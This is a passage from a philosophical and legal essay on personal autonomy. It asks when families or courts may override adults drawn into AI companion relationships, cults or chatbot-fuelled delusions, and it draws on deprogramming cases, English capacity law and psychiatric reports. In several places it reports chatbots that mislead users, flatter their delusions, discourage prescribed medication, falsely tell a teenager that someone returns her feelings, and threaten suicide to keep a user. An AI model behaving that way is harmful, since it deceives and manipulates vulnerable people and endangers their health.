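The standard objection is that whoever instills a desire in someone can also instill her endorsement of it. McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, quotes Robert Kane's example of Walden Two, B. F. Skinner's fictional community. Its members can do whatever they want, because their controllers have conditioned them since childhood to want only what they can have. They are wholehearted about their lives and have exactly the wills they want, yet Kane thinks those wills are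 not their own. Adding another level of reflection doesn't help, because if a person's approval of her desires needs checking, so does her approval of that approval, and so on without end.

### Acceptable history

John Christman's answer was to look at how the desire developed. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, set three conditions, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes in full. In slightly plainer words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

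1. she did not resist its development when attending to the process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance did not come from factors that inhibit self-reflection;
3. her reflection was minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Christman wrote mainly about desires and left open whether the conditions extend to beliefs. That matters for Daniel because his wish to free the chatbot depends on a belief about it.

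In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman later put the test in terms of alienation. A trait is not a person's own if she would want to reject and resist it on learning how she came to have it. His example is a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, and that she had suppressed the memory. If she would now disavow her devotion, it was not autonomous. But disliking the history is not enough, because someone may think her upbringing was too strict and still accept the person it made her.

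Suppose Ruth learns that the company tuned her AI companion's affection to keep subscribers. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that every relationship with an AI system involves a third party, the developer, whose goals may differ from the user's. Ruth may be disgusted, in which case her attachment fails the test. Or she may say that her late husband also set out to charm her, and that she is glad of both relationships.

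Daniel's devotion is not his own in Christman's sense if he would reject it on learning that chatbots tend to agree with their users, and that the personality he wants to free reappears because the software keeps notes on him. But his family can find out whether he would reject it only by telling him, and if he does, they have nothing left to override. So Christman's test mostly supports explaining things to people. It supports going further only when something stops a person from taking in the explanation. Christman's examples are drugs that prevent concentration, torture, intimidation and an education that left no room for questions.

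Even an explanation can mislead the person giving it. Christman describes a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reflecting on the value of her relationship. Her partner may be shaken even if she has decided to stay. Scrutinising your own commitment can likewise weaken it, even if it was genuine. So if Ruth's love faded after her children made her analyse it, that would not prove it had been false.

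In the best-known example in this debate, Alfred Mele describes Ann, a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her equally talented colleague Beth cares more about many other things. Overnight, manipulators replace Beth's values with Ann's. The next morning both women endorse their devotion to philosophy, so an account based only on their present psychology offers no way to distinguish them. Mele thinks the history of their values matters, because Ann had a part in forming hers, whereas the manipulators bypassed Beth's capacity to assess her values and decide whether to keep them.

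No chatbot changes beliefs as thoroughly as the brainwashing that philosophers imagine. Metz (2025) notes in *Unlearning Agency* that real brainwashing, unlike the imagined kind, is slow, messy and resistible. Brooks was still trying to check his belief while ChatGPT was misleading him about it.

The standard objection to historical accounts is that nobody's history is free of influence. Cyr argues that everyone begins life with a character they did not choose, so if acting from an unchosen character ruled out freedom, nobody could ever become free. He illustrates this with a Greg Egan story about a man whose brain implant draws on the neural patterns of 4,000 dead men. The man uses software that adjusts his preferences to make himself fall in love with a woman who walks into the bookshop where he works. He worries that he has not really chosen her, then decides that everybody has to make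 a life out of tastes inherited from evolution, parents and chance.

This argument defeats any test that requires a belief to be free of outside influence, but I find it less convincing about Beth. She had values that were erased without her taking any part in it, whereas a baby has none for an upbringing to erase. Most AI relationships are closer to an upbringing or a marriage. They add to what a person cares about and leave her older values in place, so she can still draw on them to object. It also doesn't count against Ruth that she can't stop loving her companion at will. McKenna observes that he can't choose, at this moment, how much he values his wife's welfare.

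### Reasons and relationships

Some philosophers think autonomy depends on a person's capacity to respond to reasons. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, describes a demanding version of this view, on which an autonomous person may have to be at least moderately responsive to reasons and reliable in forming reasonably accurate judgments. This test suits beliefs better than attachments. Daniel's family could ask him what evidence would change his mind about freeing the chatbot, and then show him some. If no evidence could ever change his mind, his belief fails the test, even if he endorses it wholeheartedly. Ruth's love doesn't rest on an argument, so the best anyone could check is whether she would leave if the companion became cruel or took her money.

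Someone judging whether a person responds to reasons can mistake disagreement for a failure to do so. Many competent people hold on to political and religious beliefs against strong evidence, which is presumably why the requirement is only for moderate responsiveness. Christman's deeper worry is that if a person's desires count as her own only when she has objectively good reasons for them, autonomy no longer has much to do with what she herself decides, even though the idea was meant to describe self-government.

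Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, distinguishes two kinds of relational account. Under causal accounts, relationships help a person develop and use her autonomy. Under constitutive accounts, her autonomy partly consists in her social position. A causal theorist would ask whether Ruth's companion makes her more or less confident with other people. A constitutive theorist might say that Ruth lacks autonomy however happy she is, because a company can alter or delete her husband and she has no say in it.

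That verdict could apply to nuns and soldiers as well as to Ruth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an account that denies autonomy to anyone who freely chooses to live under another's authority is no longer neutral between ways of life. On the same account, one remedy is to improve Ruth's position and leave her attachment alone. Gabriel and colleagues propose that users keep meaningful control over the depth and intensity of the interaction, that developers be clear about how long a system will last, and that users be able to take their data elsewhere.

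The accounts therefore disagree about both people. Ruth passes the endorsement test and probably the history test, but may fail a constitutive relational test. Daniel passes the endorsement test, may fail the history and reasons tests, and could pass the relational test if he has a job, friends and nobody giving him orders. A relative who can choose the account can find one that almost anybody would fail. Since philosophers have not settled which account is right, failing one is weak grounds for overriding someone, though failing several is much more serious.

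Daniel's refusal also needs to be considered separately from his belief. A person can lack autonomy in one respect and still have it in general, like a smoker who can't control her smoking but otherwise runs her own life. Even if Daniel's belief about the chatbot is not his own, his wish not to be locked in a room probably is. He would have had it before he opened the app, and most people share it.

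### Losing the sense that one can decide

Metz describes a kind of damage that fits the second premise much better than love or odd beliefs do. He argues that some cult members go through a "reverse agential education", which trains them to stop thinking of themselves as people who can make decisions. His main example is Heaven's Gate, where 39 members killed themselves. The group had a notebook that specified how large to make pancakes and how to twist spaghetti on a fork. Members took new names that followed a standard form, and "check-in" partners supervised their phone calls.

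Several of the men had themselves castrated, eagerly and in keeping with their beliefs. A psychiatrist assessed one man who wanted castration, found no psychosis, and judged his wish authentic and long-standing. Metz still thinks the man's agency was impaired. He says the harm lay in how members acquired their beliefs, so an observer can identify it without deciding whether the beliefs were true.

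Metz's case has two weaknesses. He relies heavily on former members' memories and on sociologists such as Zablocki, whose theory remains in dispute. He also assumes that believing oneself competent is part of being competent, which is plausible but hard to apply to a monk who has vowed obedience. Still, his description fits the Claude user who wrote "I can't think for myself" far better than it fits Ruth or Daniel, who if anything thinks too highly of his own judgment.

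If Metz is right, the remedy is to let the person practice making decisions again. He cites evidence that members regain control through anything that reaffirms their individuality, such as secretly phoning a friend outside the group or listening to banned music. Deprogramming would probably make this kind of damage worse, as the psychiatrist Saul Levine feared.

### *Peterson v. Sorlien*

An intervener who can't show beforehand that a person's refusal is not their own may hope the person will say so afterwards. Retrospective endorsement is a person's later approval of an intervention they refused at the time. The Supreme Court of Minnesota gave it legal force in *Peterson v. Sorlien* (1980).

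Susan Jungclaus Peterson finished second in her high school class and made the dean's list in her first year at college. Then she joined The Way, a religious group that sold taped courses and took at least a tenth of its members' earnings. Her grades fell, and she sold the car her father had given her. On May 24, 1976, when she was 21, her father and her former minister, Paul Sorlien, picked her up from college. Sorlien drove them to a house in Minneapolis, where the deprogrammer Kathy Mills was waiting.

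For two days Peterson lay curled up with her fingers in her ears, crying and sometimes screaming. By Wednesday she was friendly. In the following days she went roller-skating and played softball in a park within sight of two police officers. She then flew to Columbus, Ohio, with a former cult member who had been with her during the first week, and spent a week there. She took walks alone, went to a bank and spoke to an FBI agent who wanted to be sure she was safe. Her fiancé, who was still in The Way, called every day and begged her to come back, while she talked about getting him out.

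On June 9 she returned to Minneapolis, and her parents asked her to sign a paper releasing them from liability. She refused, walked outside and waved down a police car. She then rejoined her fiancé and The Way, and sued.

The jury rejected her claim of false imprisonment. It did find Mills and the owner of the house liable for intentionally causing emotional distress, and awarded $10,000 in punitive damages. The Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld both results. Its reasoning on the imprisonment claim comes down to five steps:

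1. The Way used "coercive persuasion", which undermines the capacity for informed consent.
2. Peterson's resistance during the first three days was therefore not a competent refusal.
3. Deprogramming restored her capacity, and she became "like her old self".
4. For the next thirteen days she stayed willingly.
5. Her willingness then settles whether she consented to the first three days.

The judges said her consent had become "a function of time" and would have meant less if the people holding her had not been her parents or acting for them.

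The fourth step is sound. Peterson plainly wasn't a prisoner in Ohio, and the court didn't need a theory of cults to conclude this, because she had passed through two airports without complaining to anyone.

The first step rests largely on a 1977 article by Richard Delgado, the law professor whose sources Dick Anthony later found thin. Because the defendants had won at trial, the judges also read the evidence in the light most favourable to them, so the opinion doesn't establish what The Way did to its members. The judges state the second step more firmly as the opinion goes on. They first write that Peterson's capacity "may well have been impaired", and a page later that she "only regained" it after three days. In the third step, they treat her friendliness as the sign of recovery, but someone who has given in may also be friendly.

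The fifth step is the weakest, because a person can play softball with the people who confined her without approving of the confinement. The opinion records only one occasion when anyone asked Peterson to excuse what had happened. Her parents produced the release, and she refused. By the court's own account, she had then been competent for thirteen days. She had heard her fiancé's pleas and the group's songs by telephone, but she had not been living in the controlled environment that the judges said coercive persuasion requires. If her consent depended on time, the judges gave no reason for leaving out June 9, the day she refused.

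Justice Wahl, dissenting on this point, applied the ordinary law of false imprisonment, which requires an intention to confine, actual confinement and the victim's awareness of it. Good motives are no defence. Peterson's father admitted that she had not gone to the basement bedroom willingly, and said he had held her arms from behind for perhaps half an hour. Peterson testified that Mills had threatened to have her committed to a state hospital if she didn't cooperate. Wahl accepted that parents may try to persuade an adult child without physical restraint, but if they use force, they risk failing and being sued by the child.

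Justice Otis objected that the majority's only criterion for impaired judgment was that an adult had taken up an unorthodox belief with alarming zeal. Under the majority's rule, a captive's assent "at some juncture" was enough. Otis observed that a captive might assent out of exhaustion, and only for long enough to compose herself.

The dissents seem to me clearly right about the first three days. Wahl's approach also treats later approval sensibly. A grateful daughter doesn't sue, and so gives up her claim. She has forgiven her parents, but that doesn't mean they were entitled to hold her.

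### Why approval cannot pick the rescuer

Peterson gave The Way her time and money while she was a member. In early June she wanted to rescue her fiancé from it. A few days later she was back in the group and suing the people who had taken her out. At each stage, one side could cite her approval.

This is the symmetry problem: successful conversion and successful deprogramming both leave people glad of the change, so their gladness doesn't show which change was the rescue. The Minnesota judges could give more weight to her approval during the middle period only because they had already accepted that The Way impairs judgment. Her approval added almost nothing to that premise and could not have decided the case without it. If Daniel's family took his phone away for a month and he thanked them, they would face the same difficulty, because he had thanked the chatbot too.

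The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience makes the problem worse, because such experiences raise it even without manipulation. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it substantially revises her core preferences or her experience of being herself (both definitions quoted in Friedman, 2015, *Epistemically Transformative Experience*). Having a child is a common example of both kinds.

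Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, apply this to law. Policymakers often judge an intervention by whether it leaves people better off by their own lights. For transformative choices, they argue, this standard may give no single answer, because people might be happy with either outcome. Ruth is content with her companion, but if her children had persuaded her to give it up and join a choir, she might be just as content. Either way, she might think the other life would have been worse. Paul and Sunstein think measures of welfare could sometimes settle such cases, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared. But relying on welfare changes the question from whether the attachment is Ruth's own to whether it harms her.

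A further complication is that love changes people little by little, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* points out. Smiling at a new acquaintance or having coffee with them doesn't transform anyone. There was probably no single moment when Ruth could have decided whether to become a woman with an AI husband.

### Better tests

Few philosophers now think that later approval alone can justify an intervention. Rosemary Carter defended a version of the idea in 1977. Eric Chwang, who wants to revive it, concedes that it is considered "dead in the water". He argues that the main objections apply either to both prior and later consent or to neither. This answers the objection that later consent can be manufactured, since a fraudster can obtain prior consent too. The argument is less helpful to someone deciding whether to intervene, because she can know she has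 permission only if consent comes first. Otherwise she risks someone else's liberty on the chance that they will later approve.

Later approval is better evidence when it lasts after all pressure has gone. The person should be free to leave, in touch with people on both sides, and under no threat of losing a home or a family for giving the wrong answer. Someone without a stake should ask whether they approve of the change, and ask again a year or two later. Most of the Westerners Lifton followed up would fail this test as converts to Communism, and a deprogrammed woman who is still grateful after twenty years of ordinary life would pass. What Peterson said during her thirteen days would be weak evidence, and so would what she said in the weeks after her return, when The Way sent her to a lawyer.

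But anyone who counts twenty years of gratitude in favour of a deprogramming must also count twenty years of contentment in favour of a conversion, or of a marriage to a chatbot. The test also can't authorise an intervention, because its result is only known afterwards. Beforehand, a family can only predict that a son will be grateful, and it hears mostly from former converts who are.

Advance instructions avoid some of these problems. A person could write down what she wants others to do if she changes, either before starting a relationship with an AI companion or during a spell when she is well and sceptical. Her judgment then is not shaped by the companion or by the people who might later try to separate her from it, which gives it an advantage over both her enthusiasm during the relationship and her gratitude after an intervention.

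Paul's argument limits what such an instruction can settle. Someone who has never loved a companion doesn't know what it would be like, so "if I ever say I love it, take it away" comes from a person judging a life she can't yet imagine. She is better placed to give instructions about things she already understands, such as sleep, money and friends, and others can follow those instructions without deciding whether a belief is authentic. Omar could write, "If I go three nights without sleep, call my sister and let her take me to a doctor." Daniel could ask his brother to approve any payment above a certain sum.

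People also change their minds for good reasons, so the document should include a way for its author to cancel it. Requiring a wait of a few days or a conversation with a named friend would delay a sudden change of mind without blocking a settled one. The document should also be specific, because an instruction like "Stop me if I go mad" gives a worried relative nearly as much discretion as no instruction.

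An advance instruction can also tell people not to intervene. While her first husband was alive, Ruth might have written that her children should not interfere if she ever found comfort in a machine. If her children would have relied on an instruction to intervene, they have the same reason to follow this one.

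## Capacity and harm: when may a choice be overridden?

Few people write advance instructions, so relatives who want to act against someone's refusal mostly argue from harm, for example that Daniel is emptying his savings account or that Omar has stopped sleeping. But adults are normally free to do themselves a good deal of harm, and anyone who defends the third premise of the argument for intervening has to explain why these two are not. The main question is whether serious harm can ever justify overriding the choice of an adult who is able to make it.

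### Harm to oneself

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill answered no. According to his harm principle, others may compel an adult only to prevent harm to someone else. They may reason or plead with him for his own good, but not force him. Mill didn't count offence as harm, so her children's discomfort with the word "husband" gives them no authority over Ruth. He did count unmet obligations, so if Daniel were spending money that his children needed for food, Mill would let the law make him support them, just as he would if Daniel had lost the money betting on horses.

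In Mill's best-known example, a man is about to step onto a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. The official may grab him without infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge might hold, the official should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or in a state of "excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty".

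Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). Under soft paternalism, the state may stop someone from harming himself only when his choice is not voluntary enough, or temporarily while it finds out whether it is. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism, which also allows the state to override fully voluntary choices. He thought that pressure, ignorance and clouded judgment could each make a choice less voluntary, and that the more serious and permanent the harm, the more voluntary the choice had to be for the state to respect it.

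The bridge example justifies a short delay while someone explains the danger. It is less helpful when the person has heard the warning and doesn't believe it, as often happens in a delusional spiral. Suppose the man replies that his guidebook calls the bridge sound and that officials always say this sort of thing. In 1971, Feinberg discussed a similar case in which a patient wants a drug and insists his doctor is wrong to call it harmful. Feinberg sided with the doctor, because someone who takes a harmful drug believing it is harmless has not chosen to harm himself.

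By this reasoning, Daniel's payments are less than fully voluntary if he is wrong that they will free the chatbot. But the reasoning requires an expert whose judgment should settle the question. An engineer could settle whether the payments would free the chatbot, but nobody could settle whether the chatbot is conscious or whether God wants a tithe. Another problem is that Feinberg's sliding scale requires less proof of a defect in the choice as the harm gets worse, so an alarming enough harm can justify intervention almost by itself.

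Defenders of hard paternalism reply that the law already restrains competent adults for their own good, for instance by making them wear seat belts. But a seat belt barely burdens the driver and doesn't interfere with his opinions. Seat belt laws are therefore a reasonable precedent for a spending limit on every customer's account, but a poor one for taking away Ruth's companion.

### Capacity for one decision at a time

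English law handles most of these cases by asking about capacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person is presumed able to decide for himself until it is shown that he can't. No one may treat him as incapable before taking all practicable steps to help him decide, or "merely because he makes an unwise decision". If he lacks capacity, anyone acting for him must act in his best interests and consider whether a less restrictive step would do.

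A person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves him unable to make the decision. Legal Action Group's *An overview of the Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists the abilities to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. Derby City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that assessors test these abilities for a specific decision at a particular time. They would ask whether Daniel can decide today about transferring a particular sum. He might be unable to do that and still be able to decide where to live.

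Courts can treat internet use as a separate decision when they assess capacity. Inner Temple Library's *Court of Protection judge hands down ruling on capacity* (2023) reports a case in which a man lacked capacity to make decisions about his internet and social media use, his home and his care. In a judgment published by the National Archives (2026), the parties disagreed over whether deputies with authority over a man's leisure and social activities could also decide what he did online.

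The relevant information about an AI companion would probably include that it is a program, that it may say false things, and that a company stores the conversations and can change or withdraw the product. Ruth knows all this. It is harder to judge whether someone can weigh this information, because the assessor has to distinguish someone who considers a warning and rejects it from someone who cannot consider it. It would help to ask Daniel to explain his brother's argument against the payments and say what he will live on if his brother is right.

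The Act allows less intervention over mistakes than Feinberg does, because it requires the inability to decide to come from an impairment. Allan Brooks's therapist thought Brooks was healthy and had been misled by a source he trusted. If that is right, Brooks had capacity throughout, even though he was wrong about his new mathematics.

### Capable adults under pressure

An adult can have capacity and still be unable to choose freely because someone is frightening him. *DL v A Local Authority* (2012) concerned a man in his fifties who lived with his parents, aged 90 and 85. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *DL v A Local Authority & Others* (2012), a summary by barristers, he allegedly behaved aggressively towards his parents, controlled their contact with others, and tried to make his father sign over the house. UK Human Rights Blog's *Vulnerable adults still protected by High Court's "great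 safety net"* (2012) notes that he disputed many of these allegations, but the judges assumed they were true for the purposes of the case.

The son argued that the Mental Capacity Act was a complete code, so a court could not step in when adults with capacity chose to live in a risky situation. The Court of Appeal unanimously rejected this argument, holding that the High Court still had an older protective power, its inherent jurisdiction, over adults who are under constraint, "subject to coercion or undue influence", or unable to choose freely "for some other reason". Undue influence here means exploiting someone's trust or one's power over them. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Inherent Jurisdiction Note* (2016), a 2005 judgment had extended the power to people the court only reasonably believes are in such a position.

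Lord Justice Davis warned councils not to read too much into the ruling. Adults are entitled to be eccentric, obstinate and irrational, he wrote, and an unwise choice does not justify intervention without "much more". The court also preferred orders that help a person make her own decision over orders that impose one. The barristers at 39 Essex Chambers compare this to finding an interpreter for diners who cannot read a Japanese menu, rather than choosing their dinner for them.

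The words "some other reason" seem wide enough to cover pressure from a chatbot. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants described a companion threatening suicide because a woman wanted to leave. A judge would immediately recognise that as pressure if a husband did it. Flattery and affection would not be enough, just as they are not enough when they come from a husband.

The remedy is a bigger obstacle than the wording. In *DL* the injunction restrained the son and left his parents freer. A judge cannot make an order against a chatbot, so unless there is a company or a controlling partner to restrain, the order would restrain the user, the person it is supposed to free. The best equivalent of the interpreter is probably an independent adviser who explains how the chatbot works and gives the user time to think.

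Judges can go much further. Garden Court Chambers' *A Local Authority v BF* describes a 2018 decision that judges may use this power to deprive an adult of liberty in an emergency, even if he has capacity. According to Local Government Lawyer, courts prefer to use the Act when there is reason to doubt the adult's capacity. In *Wakefield v FH*, a 2024 case published by the National Archives, the judge relied on the power although there was "no real doubt" that the woman could decide where to live and whom to see.

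English judges justify this power as a way to restore autonomy, the same justification that the sponsors of New York's deprogramming bill gave. The English power is safer than that bill only as long as judges require evidence of actual pressure, such as threats or intercepted visitors, and don't infer pressure from strange beliefs.

### Delusions and unusual beliefs

Psychiatrists, too, have had to define delusion without treating strangeness as proof. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* quotes the definition in the DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American diagnostic manual. Under that definition, a delusion is a false belief, based on a mistaken inference about the outside world, that a person holds firmly despite what almost everyone else believes and despite obvious proof to the contrary. A belief does not count if other members of the person's "culture or subculture"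 ordinarily accept it, as with an article of religious faith.

*I was trying to save the world*, a study of delusion-like ideas among Buddhist meditators, points out that without the exemption, the manual's current wording, "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change", could cover religion and conspiracy theories. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* quotes the philosopher Dominic Murphy's reason for the exemption, which is that people normally pick up strange beliefs from the culture around them. A convert who thinks her guru is divine has trusted other people, as everyone does, while a man who concludes on his own that a newsreader is sending him messages has formed his belief in a less ordinary way.

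Belief in conscious chatbots is too common to be a delusion in itself. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites a YouGov poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults thought AI systems were already conscious. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) notes that when a public figure such as Richard Dawkins says AI is conscious, some people may diagnose AI psychosis while others are glad that the mainstream is catching up. A psychiatrist therefore learns very little from Daniel's belief that his chatbot is conscious, but she would learn more if he believed it had chosen him alone to save the world.

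Online communities make the exemption hard to apply. A forum of several thousand spiralists looks like a subculture, and Murphy's reasoning covers someone who joined it first and learned the belief from other members. But many people seem to get the belief from a chatbot in private and find the forum later. The other members' agreement may well help sustain their belief, but it doesn't explain how they came to hold it. Psychiatrists also recognise *folie à deux*, in which one person passes a delusion to another, so agreement between two people isn't enough to make a culture, and nobody has said how many people are needed. A clinician can still ask whether the person held the belief before joining the community.

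*Extreme Overvalued Beliefs*, a paper on violent extremism, distinguishes delusions from overvalued ideas, which are rigid and absorbing but shared by a subculture. It says the simplest way to recognise a delusion is to look for other evidence of psychosis. This works badly for chatbot cases because, according to *Playing with the dials of belief*, a 2026 paper on how AI affects belief, people in the reported cases seldom have hallucinations or disordered thinking. Au Yeung and colleagues found that they do often lose sleep and neglect work or self-care, so a clinician may learn more from how someone has lived for the past month than from what they believe about AI.

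### Grounds for involuntary care

The law on psychiatric detention supports the same conclusion. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) says a state may not detain people simply because their views or behaviour "deviate from established norms". Outside emergencies, objective medical evidence must show a true mental disorder. The disorder must be serious enough to make confinement necessary, and the detention may last only as long as the disorder does. Detention must also have a therapeutic purpose, and the patient must be able to challenge the detention in court.

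A vague psychiatric label, such as "AI psychosis", is not enough to justify overriding someone's choice. Solicitors Journal's *B.M. v Spain* describes a November 2025 judgment about a man whom a Madrid court committed to hospital with "psychotic symptomatology to be determined". The court's own doctor seems never to have examined him. He had asked for a lawyer but had none at the hearing, which took place on Zoom. The European Court found a violation and awarded him €5,000.

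The rules for involuntary psychiatric detention differ in detail between countries. Section 2 of England's Mental Health Act 1983 allows detention for up to 28 days for assessment and initial treatment when this is necessary for the patient's health or safety or to protect others. American states generally require that the person have a mental illness and either be a danger to themselves or others or be unable to meet their basic needs. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that a state may not simply confine a person who is not dangerous and can live safely outside an institution.

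None of these rules requires a person to lack capacity. This is the clearest case in which the law allows a capable adult's choice to be overridden because of harm, provided he is mentally ill. Critics call that discrimination, since a capable cancer patient may refuse treatment that would save her life. Their objection is strong, and a soft paternalist would detain only people whose illness has damaged their ability to choose. But even current law would not allow someone to be detained just for being influenced by a chatbot, because it requires a mental illness.

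### Patients whose delusions involve chatbots

Few psychiatric patients seem to have such an illness in connection with AI. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarises a study of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Researchers linked psychosis to chatbot use in 28 of them, and in 64% of those cases the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms. Clinicians may have missed other cases, since many never ask about chatbots.

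The most legally instructive case is in Shah and Morrin (2026), *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. A London man in his thirties took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept about five hours in total over six nights. ChatGPT told him that his brain was "finally unboxed" and discouraged him from taking his prescribed antipsychotic. Doctors found that he lacked capacity to consent to admission and detained him under section 2 of the Mental Health Act.

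His care plan included the words "no ChatGPT". Shah and Morrin accept that this limited his right to receive information, but consider the ban proportionate because he lacked capacity to decide about chatbot use and because it was temporary and under review. Within two weeks he had improved enough for the hospital to end his detention, and he later agreed to keep the restriction. During a voluntary stay at a private unit, he stopped taking the antipsychotic against medical advice. He was still mildly manic and had poor insight, but the doctors judged that he had capacity to refuse it and let him stop, and he recovered anyway. The drugs he had taken before becoming ill were probably the main cause of his illness, and the doctors never had to decide how much the chatbot had contributed.

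Voluntary admission doesn't rule out compulsory treatment later. Munkholm and Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, describe a student with no personal or family history of mental illness. After eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, he believed he could predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs. He entered hospital voluntarily, but staff gave him sedatives against his will. Seven months after discharge, he had no symptoms and was working full time.

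*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a gentler approach to a 19-year-old with psychosis whose chatbot, "Noah", encouraged him to skip his medication. His clinicians told him they were worried about his health and explained how chatbots work, without arguing about whether Noah was right. They agreed with him on monthly injections and limits on his chatbot use. Over about three months, his delusions weakened and he became disappointed with Noah. This is one case, and the medication may explain most of the improvement, but he had a say in every step.

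Psychiatrists disagree about whether to recognise a separate diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues think one could help clinicians spot cases and pressure developers, but they also warn that the term implies an unproven cause. This warning matters more for families, because a diagnosis with "AI" in its name would encourage them to treat any strange belief about a chatbot as a symptom, even though the grounds for detention depend on how ill the person is, not where their ideas came from.

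### Why children are different

Parents need much less justification to intervene. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital in London after a week of total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. When they confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages in which a chatbot falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her parents would not be expected to obtain a capacity assessment before taking the phone.

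Mill excluded children from his principle because they still need others to look after them. A child's judgment is still developing, and her parents have a legal duty to protect her while it does. They also have less to override, since a 13-year-old has had little time to form settled values.

These reasons weaken as a child grows up. The Mental Capacity Act covers people from the age of 16, as Letts explains in *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, and since the *Gillick* case of 1985 English law has let younger children consent to medical treatment if they understand it well enough. Even for minors, the European Court of Human Rights allows a state to use a closed institution only as a last resort, to prevent serious risks to the child's development, and does not accept "behaviour correction" as a reason.

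Parents' special authority ends when their child turns 18. Plenty of adults are less mature than a sensible 16-year-old, but the law doesn't let parents argue case by case that their adult child is too immature to decide, and the history of deprogramming suggests why. A parent who finds a belief childish can easily conclude that the believer is still a child. Thomas Ward was 28 and Susan Wirth 35 when their parents had them seized.

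### Ruth, Daniel and Omar

Ruth's children have no legal case. She understands what her companion is, she has no illness that affects the decision, and she isn't being threatened. If she later developed dementia and mistook the companion for her late husband, she might lose the capacity to decide about using it. Others would then have to choose in her best interests, which include her own wishes and feelings, and they might well be right to let her keep it.

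Daniel's bank could reasonably delay a large payment while someone finds out whether he understands it. If he says, "It probably won't work, but I'd regret not trying," he is giving his own money to a doubtful cause, and the harm to him, though real, does not justify stopping him. If he is paying because the chatbot has told him that earlier payments worked, he is closer to Mill's man who starts across a bridge without knowing it is unsafe, and someone should show him that the payments didn't work. Under the Mental Capacity Act, others could take the decision away from him only if an impairment prevents him from weighing what he is shown, and they could take over only that decision.

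Omar needs a doctor soon. If he seems manic and is a danger to himself or others, the doctor could detain him for assessment even if he objects. Once he is sleeping again and can weigh the risks, he could refuse further treatment, as the London patient did.

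## How much proof should an intervention need?

The fourth premise of the argument for intervening is that outsiders can reliably tell when influence has overpowered someone's judgment and is doing serious damage. A doctor can examine Omar, but his sister first has to decide whether what she has seen is worth a call to the doctor. Daniel's brother's only evidence is some bank statements and a few strange conversations. In 1977, five families spent more than two weeks in a San Francisco court trying to prove that influence had overpowered their adult children's judgment and was seriously harming them.

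### The evidence in *Katz*

*Katz v. Superior Court* (Sims, 1977) concerned four women and a man, aged 21 to 26, who belonged to the Unification Church. Their parents asked Judge S. Lee Vavuris for 30-day conservatorships so that they could take their children away for what the parents' lawyers called "reality-inducing therapy". California law then let a judge appoint a conservator for any adult who was, for whatever reason, "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons".

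The parents filed nearly identical declarations. Each alleged an abrupt change of personality, a transfer of assets to the church's leaders, and mind control through "hypnosis, mesmerism, and/or brain washing". Siegel (1978) notes in *Deprogramming Religious Cultists* that groups that supported deprogramming gave families standard forms for these cases, which probably explains the resemblance. Using a form doesn't make a parent dishonest, but five matching declarations are weaker evidence than five independent ones.

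Barbara Underwood's father gave a fuller account. He said that in four years in the church, his 25-year-old daughter had lost her wide interests and her willingness to criticise anything. She worked many hours a day for no pay and had become child-like and "somewhat artificially cheerful". Her voice had changed from hoarse to high-pitched. He admitted that she looked healthy, but he thought something controlled her mind as if she were under hypnosis.

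A psychiatrist and a psychologist interviewed each of the five for about an hour and a quarter. The psychiatrist, who also relied on the parents' accounts, reported that all five had wide eyes, fixed smiles, short attention spans and small vocabularies. They credited the church with everything good and blamed it for nothing. The psychologist, who had studied returning prisoners of war, asked the five to draw pictures and thought the drawings resembled those of prisoners who had undergone coercive persuasion.

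The psychiatrist conceded that Underwood was not psychotic or hypnotised and had no standard mental illness, and he saw no sign that she would deteriorate rapidly in the next 30 days. The psychologist conceded that her own findings fitted no category in the standard diagnostic manual. But she still called the situation an emergency, and said the only suitable treatment was the kind that the staff of Freedom Ranch, in Tucson, provided. The ranch's director was one of the two former members who testified for the parents.

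All five said they wanted to stay and that nobody had restrained them. One of them, Leslie Brown, had already left the group, thought about it for four days and gone back. But their testimony also showed that recruiters had used another organisation's name and had not mentioned the church or its leader until newcomers had been around for a while.

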